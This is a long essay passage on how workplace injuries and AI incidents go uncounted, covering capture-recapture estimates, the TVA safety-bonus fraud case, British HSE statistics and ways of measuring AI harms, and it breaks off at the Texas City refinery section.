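In principle, researchers could use the same method to estimate how many AI incidents the public databases have missed. They would need to know how many incidents two databases share, but studies that combine databases tend not to report this. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combines 1,200 records from AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from OECD AIM without removing the duplicates between them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes duplicates from its collection of incidents involving children. It lists 1,143 incidents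 from OECD AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. These add up to its total of 1,331, so each incident is listed under only one database, even if others also recorded it.

The data from Allmendinger and colleagues come closest to the Swedish table. Of their 9,001 incidents, 2,872 were in AIID or AIAAIC and 6,129 were only in OECD AIM. Completing the table requires knowing how many of the 2,872 were also in OECD AIM, which should be possible to count from their released dataset. The estimated total depends heavily on this overlap. The formula gives about 11,700 incidents if the overlap is 2,000, 20,500 if it is 1,000, and 38,100 if it is 500.

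Even with the right overlap, the estimate would be hard to trust because the databases are not independent. Richards and colleagues and Ezell and colleagues note that all three draw mainly on the news, so they are likely to share the widely reported incidents and will probably all miss those that no journalist covers. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, as happens when American employers handle both the survey and the claims. The dependence is probably stronger for AI incidents, since an injured American worker can at least file a claim that her employer does not log.

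The result is a lower bound only if the records are matched accurately. Mengesha and colleagues point out that OECD AIM sometimes records a composite story alongside separate incidents, and that AIID sometimes groups closely related events under one title. Such records are hard to match, as are OECD AIM's duplicates, and more of them stay unmatched because Allmendinger and colleagues keep doubtful records apart. AIID and AIAAIC also contain near misses, while the researchers removed events without actual harm from the part of OECD AIM that matched neither. Missed matches and entries with no possible match both raise the estimate, so they could offset some or all of the effect of the shared news sources.

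At best, then, the calculation would give a rough minimum for the number of AI incidents that the press could have covered, and almost no information about the rest.

A better test would match a news-based database with records that do not come from journalists, such as complaints to a regulator, insurance claims or a company's own logs. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (November 2026) tests capture–recapture on incomplete logs of what AI agents did, but uses only synthetic data. The method still needs to be tested on a real company's logs, where a single fault could stop several logs at once.

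Regulators may eventually hold a more useful list. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. An authority could let researchers compare those reports with AIID under strict confidentiality, as the Bureau did for the Michigan study. The two lists would still not be fully independent, because a newspaper story may prompt a company to report. AI incidents also have no shared identifier like the Swedish identity number, so both lists would need to record at least the date, the place and the exact name of the system.

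## The TVA safety bonuses: being paid for a low injury count

Stone & Webster Construction, a subsidiary of the Shaw Group, could earn millions of dollars by logging fewer injuries. It worked at three nuclear plants of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity company, under a contract that took effect in September 2002. The contract paid bonuses for meeting certain goals, including a low number of injuries. According to the appeals court's opinion in *USA v. Walter Cardin* (Alarcón, 2014), the bonuses depended on "recordable" and "lost time" injuries, terms that the contract took from OSHA's regulations. Whether a cut was closed with a stitch or a butterfly bandage could therefore affect how much TVA paid, as well as the national statistics.

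Walter Cardin started at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 2003. He treated injured workers, documented their injuries and recommended how to classify them, and later did the same for the other two plants. In November 2012 a jury convicted him of eight counts of major fraud against the United States, and in April 2013 a judge sentenced him to 78 months in prison. The evidence covered more than 80 injuries that he had not recorded properly between 2004 and 2006, including broken bones, torn ligaments and hernias (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Tennessee, *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced*, 2013).

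ISHN's *Contractor falsified safety health records in order to collect bonuses* describes how Cardin classified injuries that threatened a bonus as not recordable, not involving lost time or not work-related. These classifications depend on the log's own tests of severity and cause. He did not have to forge the totals, because misclassifying individual cases was enough to lower them.

The U.S. Attorney's Office put the bonuses at more than $2.5 million. In its report for October 2008 to March 2009, the TVA Office of the Inspector General put the company's false claims at nearly $3.1 million. The company settled for $6.2 million, double the inspector general's figure, and accepted two years of monitoring. It admitted no wrongdoing, according to *Shaw Group To Pay $6 Million For Unit's Improper Records* in the trade magazine ENR.

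The $2.5 million averages about $31,000 for each of the 80 injuries, but the pressure was probably much greater for some injuries than for others, because the company earned a bonus if it kept injuries below a set level. Suppose the company earns $500,000 if a plant has fewer than five recordable injuries in a year. It would lose nothing for the first four injuries and the full $500,000 for the fifth.

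Cardin testified that he had only followed the company's protocol, that two more levels of review followed his, and that his superiors were responsible for the misclassifications. On appeal he conceded that nearly all the injuries discussed at the trial were recordable, but called his classifications mistakes. He also said he had received no direct financial benefit. But investigators had found emails from him that linked the bonuses to his classifications, and the trial judge found that he had lied on the stand. The appeals court upheld the conviction and the sentence.

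Investigators could not have caught him from the log alone. They spent six years on the case, reviewed more than 500,000 documents and interviewed hundreds of witnesses. Almost 40 injured workers testified, and their accounts and medical records contradicted the log. In effect, the investigators carried out a matching study of a single company, with the power to demand documents.

Some workers testified that because of the fraud they could not get proper treatment or waited too long for it. The U.S. attorney added that workers had become more reluctant to report injuries and that hazards had gone uncorrected. If so, hiding injuries lowered the share that reached the log and also made the work more dangerous, while the recorded rate looked good.

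### Filters before the log

A single prosecution cannot show how common such fraud is, and most missing injuries probably go uncounted without fraud. Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, describe the path from an injury to a statistic as a series of filters. The cases that get through tend to be more severe and visible.

An injury can still go unrecorded after the worker reports it. Her supervisor has to believe that it is real and came from work. The supervisor then has to give her a day off or lighter duties, or she has to find a way to pay for treatment. The log's severity test depends largely on time off and treatment, so an employer who discourages both can keep some injuries below the threshold without writing anything false.

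Some employers changed how they counted injuries. In 1997 OSHA cited a plastics factory whose human resources manager counted only injuries that required a hospital stay, cost more than $200 to treat or led to three doctor's appointments. Managers at a baseball cap factory combined new injuries with old ones in a single report. Azaroff and colleagues also note that the National Academy of Sciences found serious, wilful under-reporting at several of the largest American corporations in 1987. The companies wanted to avoid inspections, and plants within a company competed for the lowest injury rate.

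Pressure for a low count can also discourage workers from reporting injuries to the record-keeper at all. In one study of 98 employees at several industrial sites, more than 85 percent had work-related injuries or illnesses, but fewer than 5 percent had officially reported one. Employees mentioned fear of discipline and of seeming to complain. The company also had a goal of no reported injuries and rewarded low numbers. The study can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the fear.

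Management's general attitude seems to affect reporting too. Probst and colleagues compared 37 construction companies in 2008 and found significantly more under-reporting where workers shared a sense that their company did not take safety seriously (a poor "safety climate"). If careless companies also hide more injuries, the recorded rates will understate the gap between them and careful companies, and may reverse it.

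### How many workers stay silent

Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies of whether workers tell anyone about their injuries or illnesses. Across these studies, between 20 and 91 percent of workers had not reported them. The most common reasons included fear, the time and effort involved, and a belief that the injury was minor or part of the job.

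The range is wide partly because the studies measured different things. The share of workers who did not report to management ranged from 20 to 74 percent, and the share who did not file a workers' compensation claim ranged from 25 to 91 percent. The 91 percent figure comes from nursing-home workers who had low back pain at least once in three months, and many of those who did not file may have had nothing to claim for.

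The 20 percent comes from *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (2013), a survey of apprentice carpenters by Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues. Of the carpenters who had ever been injured at work, 77 percent had told an employer about at least one injury, so 23 percent had never reported any. A carpenter who had hidden four injuries and reported a fifth would be among the 77 percent. Neither end of the range is a good estimate of the share of injuries that workers hide.

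### Prizes and punishments

In the same survey, one of the few sources of numbers on rewards, Lipscomb and colleagues asked 1,020 apprentices in the St. Louis and Chicago areas about their current building site. The table shows the share, calculated from the counts in the paper, who said injuries there were reported always or most of the time.

| On the current site | Carpenters with this policy | Other carpenters |
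|---|---|---|
| Cash or prizes for workers without an injury | 56% | 45% |
| Rewards for crews with few reported injuries | 57% | 46% |
| Rewards for supervisors with few reported injuries | 47% | 47% |
| Discipline, or threats of it, for injured workers | 24% | 48% |

Discipline was associated with half as much reporting, as one would expect. But rewards for individuals and crews were associated with more reporting, so Kyung and colleagues list injury-free bonuses among the factors that help it. That is a fair reading of the table, though the paper's abstract says that, apart from discipline, there was "minimal evidence of association" between incentive schemes and reporting.

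The carpenters' answers do not show that bonuses encourage workers to report. Employers who can organise a prize scheme may also have a safety officer and a clear reporting procedure, and rewards often came with safety coaching. The carpenters were also estimating whether their colleagues reported injuries, and a new apprentice in a crew that hides its injuries well may believe that everyone reports them.

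Another survey question avoids this last problem because it was about the carpenters themselves. About 63 percent of those on sites with individual prizes felt that they could report an injury without worrying about their job, against 64 percent of the others. On sites that used discipline, 30 percent felt this way, against 66 percent of the others. Punishment was therefore strongly associated with fear, and there was no sign that prizes reduced it.

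In their written comments, the carpenters disagreed about prizes. One thought prizes were the only thing that made people try harder to be safe. Another described the message to crews as "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days."

None of these results closely tests the TVA arrangement, in which a client paid a whole company. The supervisors' rewards are the closest equivalent, but only 58 of the carpenters in the table worked on sites that had them. The confidence interval is wide enough to include both a quarter less reporting and a third more.

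GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2012 that there was little research on how incentive schemes affect injury reporting, although several experts saw a link between the two for certain types of scheme. It recommended that OSHA give consistent guidance on these schemes and cover them in its instructions to inspectors, and OSHA agreed.

### Insurance premiums

Even an employer without a bonus scheme may save money when workers do not report injuries. Azaroff and colleagues explain that compensation claims can raise an employer's premiums, but treatment under ordinary health insurance usually does not. A construction firm's record of claims also affects its chances of winning contracts. Some employers tell workers not to let the doctor know that an injury happened at work.

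Fifteen percent of the carpenters knew of colleagues who had used private health insurance for a work injury. Of these 150, 64 percent said that people who file claims are unpopular or risk losing their jobs, and 31 percent mentioned keeping the employer's premiums low. Azaroff and colleagues also cite a study of 168 carpenters treated for work injuries at a Vermont hospital, where workers' compensation paid only 37 percent of the bills. Claims can therefore miss many injuries, but this figure doesn't show how many are missing because of premiums.

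These premiums also weaken the main check on the log. Researchers use compensation claims to find injuries that employers left out, but an employer who wants both a low recorded injury rate and a low premium has a reason to keep an injury off both lists. A capture–recapture estimate of total injuries that treats the lists as independent will then be too low.

### Fewer injuries or fewer reports

There is a good argument for rewarding low injury rates, because a contractor that earns more when fewer people get hurt has a reason to repair scaffolding, slow down a rushed job and train its staff. Insurance premiums linked to claims also make dangerous firms pay more of the cost of the harm they cause. But the injury count can fall either because fewer people get hurt or because firms hide injuries, and the count alone can't distinguish the two.

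Comparing injuries that are hard to hide with injuries that are easy to hide is one way to tell safer work from reduced reporting. Suppose recorded sprains and cuts fall by 40 percent after a company introduces a bonus. If amputations and hospital admissions fall by a similar amount, the work has probably become safer. If these severe injuries stay the same, workers or managers have probably stopped reporting some of the lesser injuries. The test is imperfect, because better housekeeping might prevent sprains without preventing amputations, and most companies have too few severe injuries in a year to show a trend.

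Morantz, a law professor at Stanford, found this kind of divergence in American coal mines. Unionised mines had 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths than comparable non-union mines, but they reported more injuries in total. Their miners were probably both safer and more willing to report injuries. An inspector who ranked the mines by total injuries would have concluded that the unionised ones were more dangerous.

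The most convincing evidence would come from a trial. A large company could introduce a bonus at randomly chosen sites and measure injuries at all its sites, using anonymous surveys or health insurance records that would not affect the bonus. The carpenters' survey compared sites at one point in time.

Companies can also reward workers for reporting hazards or completing repairs, rather than for a low injury count. When Cardin went to prison, OSHA's head, David Michaels, criticised "purely rate-based incentive programs" (Safety News Alert, *Manager going to prison for hiding injuries to get safety bonus*). His criticism did not rule out schemes that reward prevention.

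### The ban on retaliation

American law has long forbidden employers to punish workers for reporting injuries, but for decades OSHA generally depended on the worker to file a complaint within 30 days. In 2016 OSHA added a ban on retaliation to its recordkeeping rules, which let inspectors cite an employer even if nobody had complained. The rule also required employers to have a reasonable procedure for reporting injuries. OSHA warned at the time that an employer might break the rule by withholding a bonus because someone had reported an injury, or by testing every injured worker for drugs.

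In October 2018 OSHA relaxed this interpretation. Employers could keep bonuses based on injury rates if they took steps to make sure workers felt free to report, for example by also rewarding people who pointed out hazards. OSHA also accepted most drug testing after accidents. The ban itself stayed in place, and in 2023 Kyung and colleagues still described American employers as subject to it.

The ban on retaliation is hard to enforce against an employer that waits before retaliating. One carpenter wrote that his company waited two or three months after an injury and then fired the worker. The ban also covers only what an employer does to its workers, so it does not stop a client from offering a contractor money for a low injury count, as TVA did.

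### Records that can end up in court

AI developers, too, may have financial reasons to keep few records of harm. AIID's founder, Sean McGregor, hoped companies would contribute their own incidents, but few have. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames liability law. To win damages, a person generally has to show that she was harmed. A developer's incident file records harm and its causes, and a court can order the developer to hand it over. The companies that understand the failures best therefore risk the most by describing them.

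McGregor cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. He also mentions lawsuits against OpenAI and a settlement by Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide.

The lawsuits and the shortage of company reports are both well documented, but the claim that the lawsuits cause the shortage is McGregor's inference. It is plausible, and he has spent eight years trying to persuade companies to share incidents, but he does not name a company that stopped keeping records because of legal advice. Developers might also stay silent to protect their reputations, or because in most cases nobody requires them to report. Some did publish accounts of their own systems' misbehaviour in 2026, so fear of lawsuits does not always prevent disclosure.

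If McGregor is right, the pressure may be stronger on an AI developer than on most employers. Workers' compensation pays injured American workers without proof of fault, and in return they usually cannot sue their employers. OSHA's rules also state that a log entry does not mean anyone was at fault. A chatbot's user has no such insurance and keeps the right to sue, so recording incidents honestly could cost the developer much more.

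Liability also gives developers a reason to investigate harm, because a company that ignores complaints may look negligent in court. McGregor himself tells company lawyers that incident reporting is the best way to support a claim that their products are becoming safer. Nobody seems to have measured whether lawsuits lead developers to keep more records or fewer.

McGregor says that many companies already collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports. He advises them to have their lawyers turn internal incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That could make products safer, but outsiders would learn little from it. A harmful answer filed as a bug may be fixed quickly and never appear in any count of harms.

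He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because companies are used to sharing information about software vulnerabilities and that information is less likely to help someone sue them. If governments follow his advice, the early official data will cover hacking much more fully than bad medical advice, regardless of which does more harm. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of incident terms and create a route to federal reporting that begins with voluntary steps. Others have proposed safe harbours, which would protect companies that report honestly from some penalties.

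### The developer that looks harder

A developer can also keep its count low by not looking for harm. Two imaginary developers, A and B, each handle 10 million conversations a year. B's chatbot does half as much harm as A's, but B reviews eight times as many conversations. Both choose conversations at random and recognise every harmful one they review.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
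| Harmful conversations | 500 | 250 |
| Share of conversations reviewed | 5% | 40% |
| Harmful conversations found | 25 | 100 |
| Found per 10,000 reviewed | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A newspaper that compared the 25 cases with the 100 would call B four times as dangerous. Dividing each count by the number of conversations reviewed gives the right answer. Both developers have the same total number of conversations, so dividing by that would leave the fourfold difference unchanged.

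This reversal follows from arithmetic, and the mines Morantz studied show that something similar can happen in practice. We can only infer whether it already influences AI developers. Nothing in McGregor's account shows a developer cutting back its monitoring to look safer, or a customer paying one for a low incident count. But a buyer could easily write such a payment into a contract, as TVA did, and the developer's own staff would then decide which conversations counted as harmful.

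A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring developers to publish how many conversations they reviewed and how they chose them, along with the number of harmful ones. Developers often use filters to find suspicious conversations, so the share of reviewed conversations that were harmful would look worse for a targeted search than for a random one. Developers would therefore need to report a random sample separately. An outside reviewer would also need to classify some of the same conversations without seeing the developer's labels, because a developer under pressure could still do what Cardin did and call a harmful case harmless.

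## Four ways Britain counts work-related harm

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses reports that employers must file by law, a household survey, reports from specialist doctors, and statistical estimates of work-related cancers, which can't be traced to work case by case. It uses more than employers' reports because an employer who gains from a low injury count has little control over what workers tell a survey interviewer or a hospital doctor.

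The employers' reports and the survey show different recent trends. The table takes the 2025/26 results from Ingham (2026), *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year*, and earlier figures from HSE's *Non-fatal injuries at work in Great Britain* and HSE's update for 2024/25.

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with a non-fatal injury (survey) | 604,000 | 680,000 | 688,000 |
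| Non-fatal injuries to employees (employers' reports) | 61,663 | 59,219 | 58,298 |

The survey estimate rose by 14 percent over two years, while employers' reports fell by 5 percent. The totals should differ, because employers have to report only the more serious injuries, but it is odd for them to move in opposite directions.

### The legal duty

Employers report under the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations (RIDDOR). According to HSE's *Consultation document on proposed amendments to the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases* (2026), they must report deaths, certain injuries, diagnosed cases of listed diseases, and "dangerous occurrences", which are near misses that could easily have killed or seriously injured someone.

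British employers must report a non-fatal injury to a worker if it is on a list of specified injuries or keeps her from her usual job for more than seven days. The list includes amputations and most broken bones, though not broken fingers, thumbs or toes. Medical treatment is not a criterion, as it is for the American log. If the cook who sliced her palm gets a stitch and is back in the kitchen the next day, an American employer has to log the injury but a British one doesn't have to report it. British employers also gain less by offering light duties. A warehouse worker who spends a fortnight at a desk because she can't lift crates has still been unable to do her usual job, so her injury must be reported.

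Until April 2012 the threshold was three days. According to its announcement on WiredGov, HSE expected the change to remove about 30,000 reports a year, and it also gave employers 15 days to report instead of 10. HSE's *Effect on RIDDOR statistics following recent legal and system changes* puts the effect at about 29 percent fewer reports in the category concerned. Reports of major injuries, whose definition stayed the same that year, showed no discernible change, whereas a general loss of interest in reporting would probably have reduced both.

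In October 2013, a list of specified injuries replaced the definition of a major injury, which cut reports in that group by about 10 percent. Some injuries that no longer qualified, such as dislocations, were then counted as over-seven-day cases. HSE marks these breaks in the data on its charts. Employers must still keep records of over-three-day injuries, although the regulator no longer receives them.

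RIDDOR is much weaker on illness. After a government review in 2011, the list of reportable diseases shrank from 47 to 6 (Clyde & Co, *HSE launches public consultation on RIDDOR Reforms*, 2026). Stress is not among them, although 891,000 workers reported in the 2025/26 survey that they had stress, depression or anxiety caused or made worse by work. HSE has proposed a longer list but acknowledges that a business may avoid reporting ill health to protect its reputation with future recruits.

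HSE recorded 126 workers killed in 2025/26, and it believes it knows of virtually every fatal accident within its scope. Staff investigate each death and check it against other sources, so the figure doesn't depend on the employer's form. HSE has no efficient way to verify employers' reports of non-fatal injuries, and its *RIDDOR Background Quality Report* (2025) estimates that employers report only about half of the reportable injuries to employees. HSE publishes the number without correcting for the missing half. It warns that reporting varies between industries, so their reported rates are hard to compare.

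### What compulsion achieves in the United States

Half is a poor reporting rate for a legal duty, but American employers have done no better. In January 2015 OSHA began to require employers under its direct authority to report any hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. Before that, they had to report a non-fatal accident only if it put at least three workers in hospital. Employers reported 10,388 severe injuries in the first year, including 7,636 hospital admissions and 2,644 amputations, according to *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2016) by OSHA's David Michaels. OSHA thought that perhaps half or more of all severe injuries were still going unreported, based partly on the much larger number of claims received by state compensation programmes.

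Some employers ignore a reporting duty. Under a separate rule, many American workplaces must send OSHA a yearly electronic summary of their injury log. GAO reported in 2021 that employers had not filed summaries for more than half of the workplaces that appeared to be covered from 2016 to 2018. In 2019, OSHA identified nearly 220,000 employers that might not have filed and mailed reminder cards to about 27,000 of them. It cited only 255 employers for failing to file between December 2017 and September 2019.

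A missing return is easier to find than an injury missing from a return. OSHA could compare its returns with a list of workplaces to see which had sent nothing, although such lists contain errors and some of those employers may have been exempt. It can't tell from a return that somebody left out an injury.

Compulsory reporting is still useful despite these results. Voluntary schemes can do far worse, as the low take-up of the American railroads' near-miss scheme showed. The 10,388 reports also told OSHA which workplaces had just had a serious injury, and it would not otherwise have heard about most of them so soon. Inspectors can use a list that is missing half of all amputations to decide where to go next week, but statisticians can't use it to tell whether amputations are increasing unless they know that the missing proportion has stayed the same.

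### Asking the workers

HSE estimates the missing half using the Labour Force Survey, which the Office for National Statistics runs. As of early 2026, about 36,000 households respond each quarter, according to HSE's *Data sources*. In the January to March interviews, people say whether they had an accident at work in the past 12 months and how long it kept them off work. The survey excludes road accidents. People with several injuries describe only the most recent, so the survey counts injured people rather than injuries.

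HSE's *Measures of workplace injury* gives the formula:

**reporting level = rate of injuries that employers report ÷ rate of reportable injuries in the survey × 100**

The estimated reporting rate depends on whether the total includes injuries that employers did not have to report. Employers made 59,219 reports in 2024/25, equal to 48 percent of the number of injured workers in the survey who were off work for more than seven days (124,000). The reports equal 9 percent of the survey's full total of 680,000 injured workers, and the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, mentions a figure of less than 10 percent in its response to HSE's consultation. That full total includes 556,000 workers who were off for seven days or less, and employers did not have to report most of those cases.

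This calculation is rough because the 124,000 include self-employed people, while the employers' reports cover employees and include broken arms even when the worker returned quickly. HSE uses the survey answers to match the legal definition as closely as it can, then compares rates for employees. It still finds that employers report about half of reportable injuries.

This method compares two totals without checking whether the same injuries are in both, as capture–recapture would. Reports that employers didn't need to file can therefore offset required reports that they failed to file. HSE removes the unneeded reports where it can. It thinks over-reporting is common enough to be worth reducing, but the TUC disputes this. If 6,000 of the 59,219 reports weren't required, the rough figure would fall from 48 to 43 percent.

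Sampling error is a problem even in a survey this large, because few respondents have been seriously hurt. Suppose the sample contains 35,000 workers. At the 2024/25 rate of 2,070 injuries per 100,000 workers, about 725 would have been injured, including about 132 who were off work for more than a week. In a simple random sample, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly twice the square root of the number of cases. The margin is about 7 percent for all injuries, or 50,000 people in the national estimate, and 17 percent for the longer absences. With a 17 percent margin, the rough reporting level of 48 percent could be anything from 41 to 58 percent, even if everyone answered accurately. HSE's *LFS Background Quality Report* explains that HSE's own margins also account for the survey's more complex design.

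The numbers are smaller still for a single industry. HSE does not publish estimates that rest on fewer than 20 people in the sample, and it often pools three or five years of data to get enough cases. Pooling makes the estimates steadier but slower to show a change.

HSE's *Data Sources* (2025) reports that falling response rates in recent years have widened the survey's margins of error. During the pandemic, interviewers also had to stop making first visits in person, and the people they reached by telephone were less representative. Since late 2023 the statistics office has brought back visits, enlarged the sample and offered people more for taking part. More households now respond than the roughly 31,000 HSE reported in November 2025, which should reduce the sampling error.

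However, more replies don't necessarily remove bias, because people who don't respond may differ from those who do, as employers may in the American survey. For example, a warehouse worker on long shifts may be harder to reach and more likely to be hurt.

Changes to the weights can also affect a trend. In December 2024 the statistics office used newer population figures to revise them for the period since early 2019. HSE had already released its 2023/24 results, so some of the rise from 604,000 may come from the new weights, and some from sampling error. It would be wrong to conclude from the table that British workplaces are becoming more dangerous, or from the employers' reports alone that they are becoming safer.

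The survey answers also have limits. About a third come from someone else in the household, usually a spouse, who may not have heard about a cut hand ten months ago. For illness, people also have to judge the cause, and they may blame work for a bad back that came from gardening or fail to connect a disease with a job they left long before. Still, the survey can include injured workers who told nobody at their company, and changes in the reporting law don't affect it. After the reporting threshold changed in 2012, HSE could still use the answers to estimate how many people had been off work for more than three days.

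### What doctors notice

HSE collects specialist doctors' reports of suspected work-related illness through The Health and Occupation Reporting network (THOR), run from Manchester University. Chest and skin specialists volunteer to report new cases that they think are more likely than not to come from work, and name the substance or activity they suspect. A bakery owner may know only that an employee has a cough, but a chest specialist who treats workers from several bakeries can test them, ask what they handle, and suspect that flour is the cause.

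HSE considers doctors' reports probably the best British source on the causes of occupational asthma and contact dermatitis. The reports can also reveal new risks, because doctors can describe a hazard that doesn't yet have a code. Employers are less likely to notice a pattern of cases, especially if each has only one sick worker.

The totals are much less reliable. To limit the work, the organisers ask most doctors to report for only one randomly chosen month a year. The organisers then multiply those cases by 12, so each case these doctors forget to report lowers the annual estimate by 12. Only about 20 specialists report all year.

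The statisticians try to allow for changes in who takes part by estimating the trend for each doctor and then combining the trends. If an unusually diligent dermatologist retires, the national trend should not fall just because her reports stop. It is harder to correct for fatigue. There is evidence that some doctors report less as the years go by, and a doctor who is losing interest sends in fewer cases each year, just as he would if the disease were becoming rarer.

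A parallel scheme for general practitioners showed how much the reporting schedule matters. Some doctors reported every month and others for one month a year. In 2010 those who reported for one month a year recorded far more cases per month of reporting. HSE could not say why, though it suggested that patients might see several doctors in the same practice. The monthly reporters may also have tired of reporting, which would make their figures too low. Or the others may have saved up cases for their allotted month, in which case multiplying their figures by 12 gave too high a total. The scheme covered about 1 percent of general practitioners and produced statistics only for 2005 to 2015.

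A specialist reports a case to THOR only if the patient visits a general practitioner, the general practitioner refers her, and the specialist is taking part. Nobody knows exactly how many cases are missed as a result. THOR mostly records serious or puzzling cases, so a rise in referrals can look like a rise in disease.

### Counting cancers without identifying them

For most cancers linked to work, doctors usually can't tell whether work caused a particular case. A lung tumour in a retired builder may come from asbestos, cigarettes, both or neither, and the exposure may have ended 40 years before the diagnosis. The main exception is mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Asbestos causes nearly all mesothelioma in Britain, so officials can count the deaths from death certificates. HSE reports 2,146 for 2024.

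For other diseases, the British scheme that pays benefits to disabled workers often looks for evidence that an occupation at least doubles the risk of the disease. If it does, at least half of the cases among its workers are due to the job. Any one worker's case is then at least as likely as not to come from the job, so the scheme can pay without proof of what caused that particular case.

This rule has an odd effect when a job raises the risk by less. In a hypothetical population of a million people, a tenth worked with a dust that makes a particular cancer 1.5 times as likely. Without the dust, one person in a thousand would get the cancer.

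| | People | Cancers | Cancers expected without the dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with the dust | 100,000 | 150 | 100 |
| Did not | 900,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,050 | 1,000 |

The dust caused 50 cancers. Each of the 150 exposed patients has only a one in three chance of being among those 50, so none of them would meet the test for compensation, and a count of proven cases would be zero.

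Epidemiologists instead estimate the attributable fraction, the share of all cases in a population that would not have occurred without the exposure:

**attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p(RR − 1)]**

Here p is the share of people exposed, and RR, the relative risk, is the exposed group's risk divided by the risk of similar unexposed people. The numerator is the extra cancers caused by the exposure, as a proportion of the number expected without it, and the denominator is all cancers on the same scale. In the example, p is 0.1 and RR is 1.5, so the fraction is 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or 4.8 percent, which is the same as 50 out of 1,050.

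Rushton and colleagues applied this approach in *Occupation and cancer in Britain* (2010). They took relative risks from published studies of established and probable carcinogens and used national data to estimate how many people had been exposed. For solid tumours they counted exposure between 1956 and 1995, since these cancers can take 10 to 50 years to appear. They attributed about 8,000 cancer deaths in 2005 to work, or 5.3 percent of the total (8.2 percent for men and 2.3 percent for women). They also attributed about 13,700 new cancers in 2004 to work, or 4.0 percent of the total.

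Accidents at work now kill about 125 people a year, so the deaths that nobody can identify individually far outnumber those that HSE investigates. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the relative risks used to calculate it. More than half of the women's new cases were breast cancers that the researchers attributed to shift work, which counted as a probable cause. Travis and colleagues, in *Night Shift Work and Breast Cancer Incidence* (2016), later examined three large British studies and found little or no extra risk. If the relative risk is 1, the formula attributes no cases to shift work. On that evidence, nearly 2,000 cases would disappear from the estimate without any change in women's health.

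The comparison group is the most common source of error. Suppose the 100,000 people who worked with the dust also smoked more than everyone else, and would have had 125 cancers even without the dust. Then the dust caused 25 cancers, not 50. Researchers need unexposed people who are otherwise similar, or enough information about smoking and other differences to adjust for them.

### Which AI harms suit which method

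A legal duty to report works best for harm that a company is almost certain to notice, such as a delivery robot breaking someone's leg. The British and American results suggest that a regulator would still miss many of these cases. The regulator would also need a list of the companies that operate such robots to tell those that had no accidents from those that ignored the law.

A survey would suit harm that people notice but have no reason to report to the developer, such as losing money to a fraudster with a cloned voice or paying a penalty because of a chatbot's wrong tax advice. It would also produce a rate, because interviewers can ask everyone how much they use AI. It would not work for rare harm. A survey of 36,000 people would find about 36 cases of a harm that affected one person in 1,000, but only three or four of a harm that affected one in 10,000, which is too few for HSE to publish.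 A survey would also miss harm that people don't know about. A rejected job applicant, for example, may not know that software screened out her application.

Doctors could notice harm that a patient doesn't connect with AI. A psychiatrist who sees several people whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots may recognise a pattern before any developer or journalist does, and poison specialists could do the same with overdoses that followed a chatbot's advice. Doctors would also see some cases of self-harm. A network like THOR could describe these cases in detail and warn others early. It could not reliably show whether they were becoming more common, especially since news stories about chatbots would prompt doctors to ask more patients about chatbot use.

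The attributable fraction is meant for harm that is already common without AI, such as depression or unemployment. Suppose 30 percent of teenagers use companion chatbots, and depression is 1.2 times as common among them as among other teenagers. The formula gives 0.06 ÷ 1.06, so chatbots would account for 5.7 percent of teenage depression. But depressed teenagers may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, and if that explains the whole difference, the true figure is zero.

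Researchers studying harm from AI often lack a good comparison group. When most people use a product, those who don't are likely to differ in age, income or attitude. Many people also use AI without realising it, through a search engine or a bank, so researchers may put them in the wrong group. AI also keeps changing, and a developer may replace a model several times before a study of it is finished. Epidemiologists could follow asbestos workers for decades because asbestos stayed the same.

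For some questions, researchers can create their own comparison. For example, they can give a hiring program the same CV under two names and see whether the scores differ. They can't test a feature's effect on teenagers' depression this way, so a developer would have to release the feature in some regions before others, or offer it to randomly chosen users first, and let independent researchers compare the groups' health.

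## The Texas City refinery: a low injury rate before an explosion

An injury count can mislead people even if nobody hides an injury. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Before the explosion, the site's recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The rate had been falling, and BP's executives thought safety was improving.

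The explosion happened as operators restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet and wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm failed. The liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top, and the pressure opened three relief valves. The valves sent the liquid to a drum with a tall stack that was open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people who died were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

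### A record year

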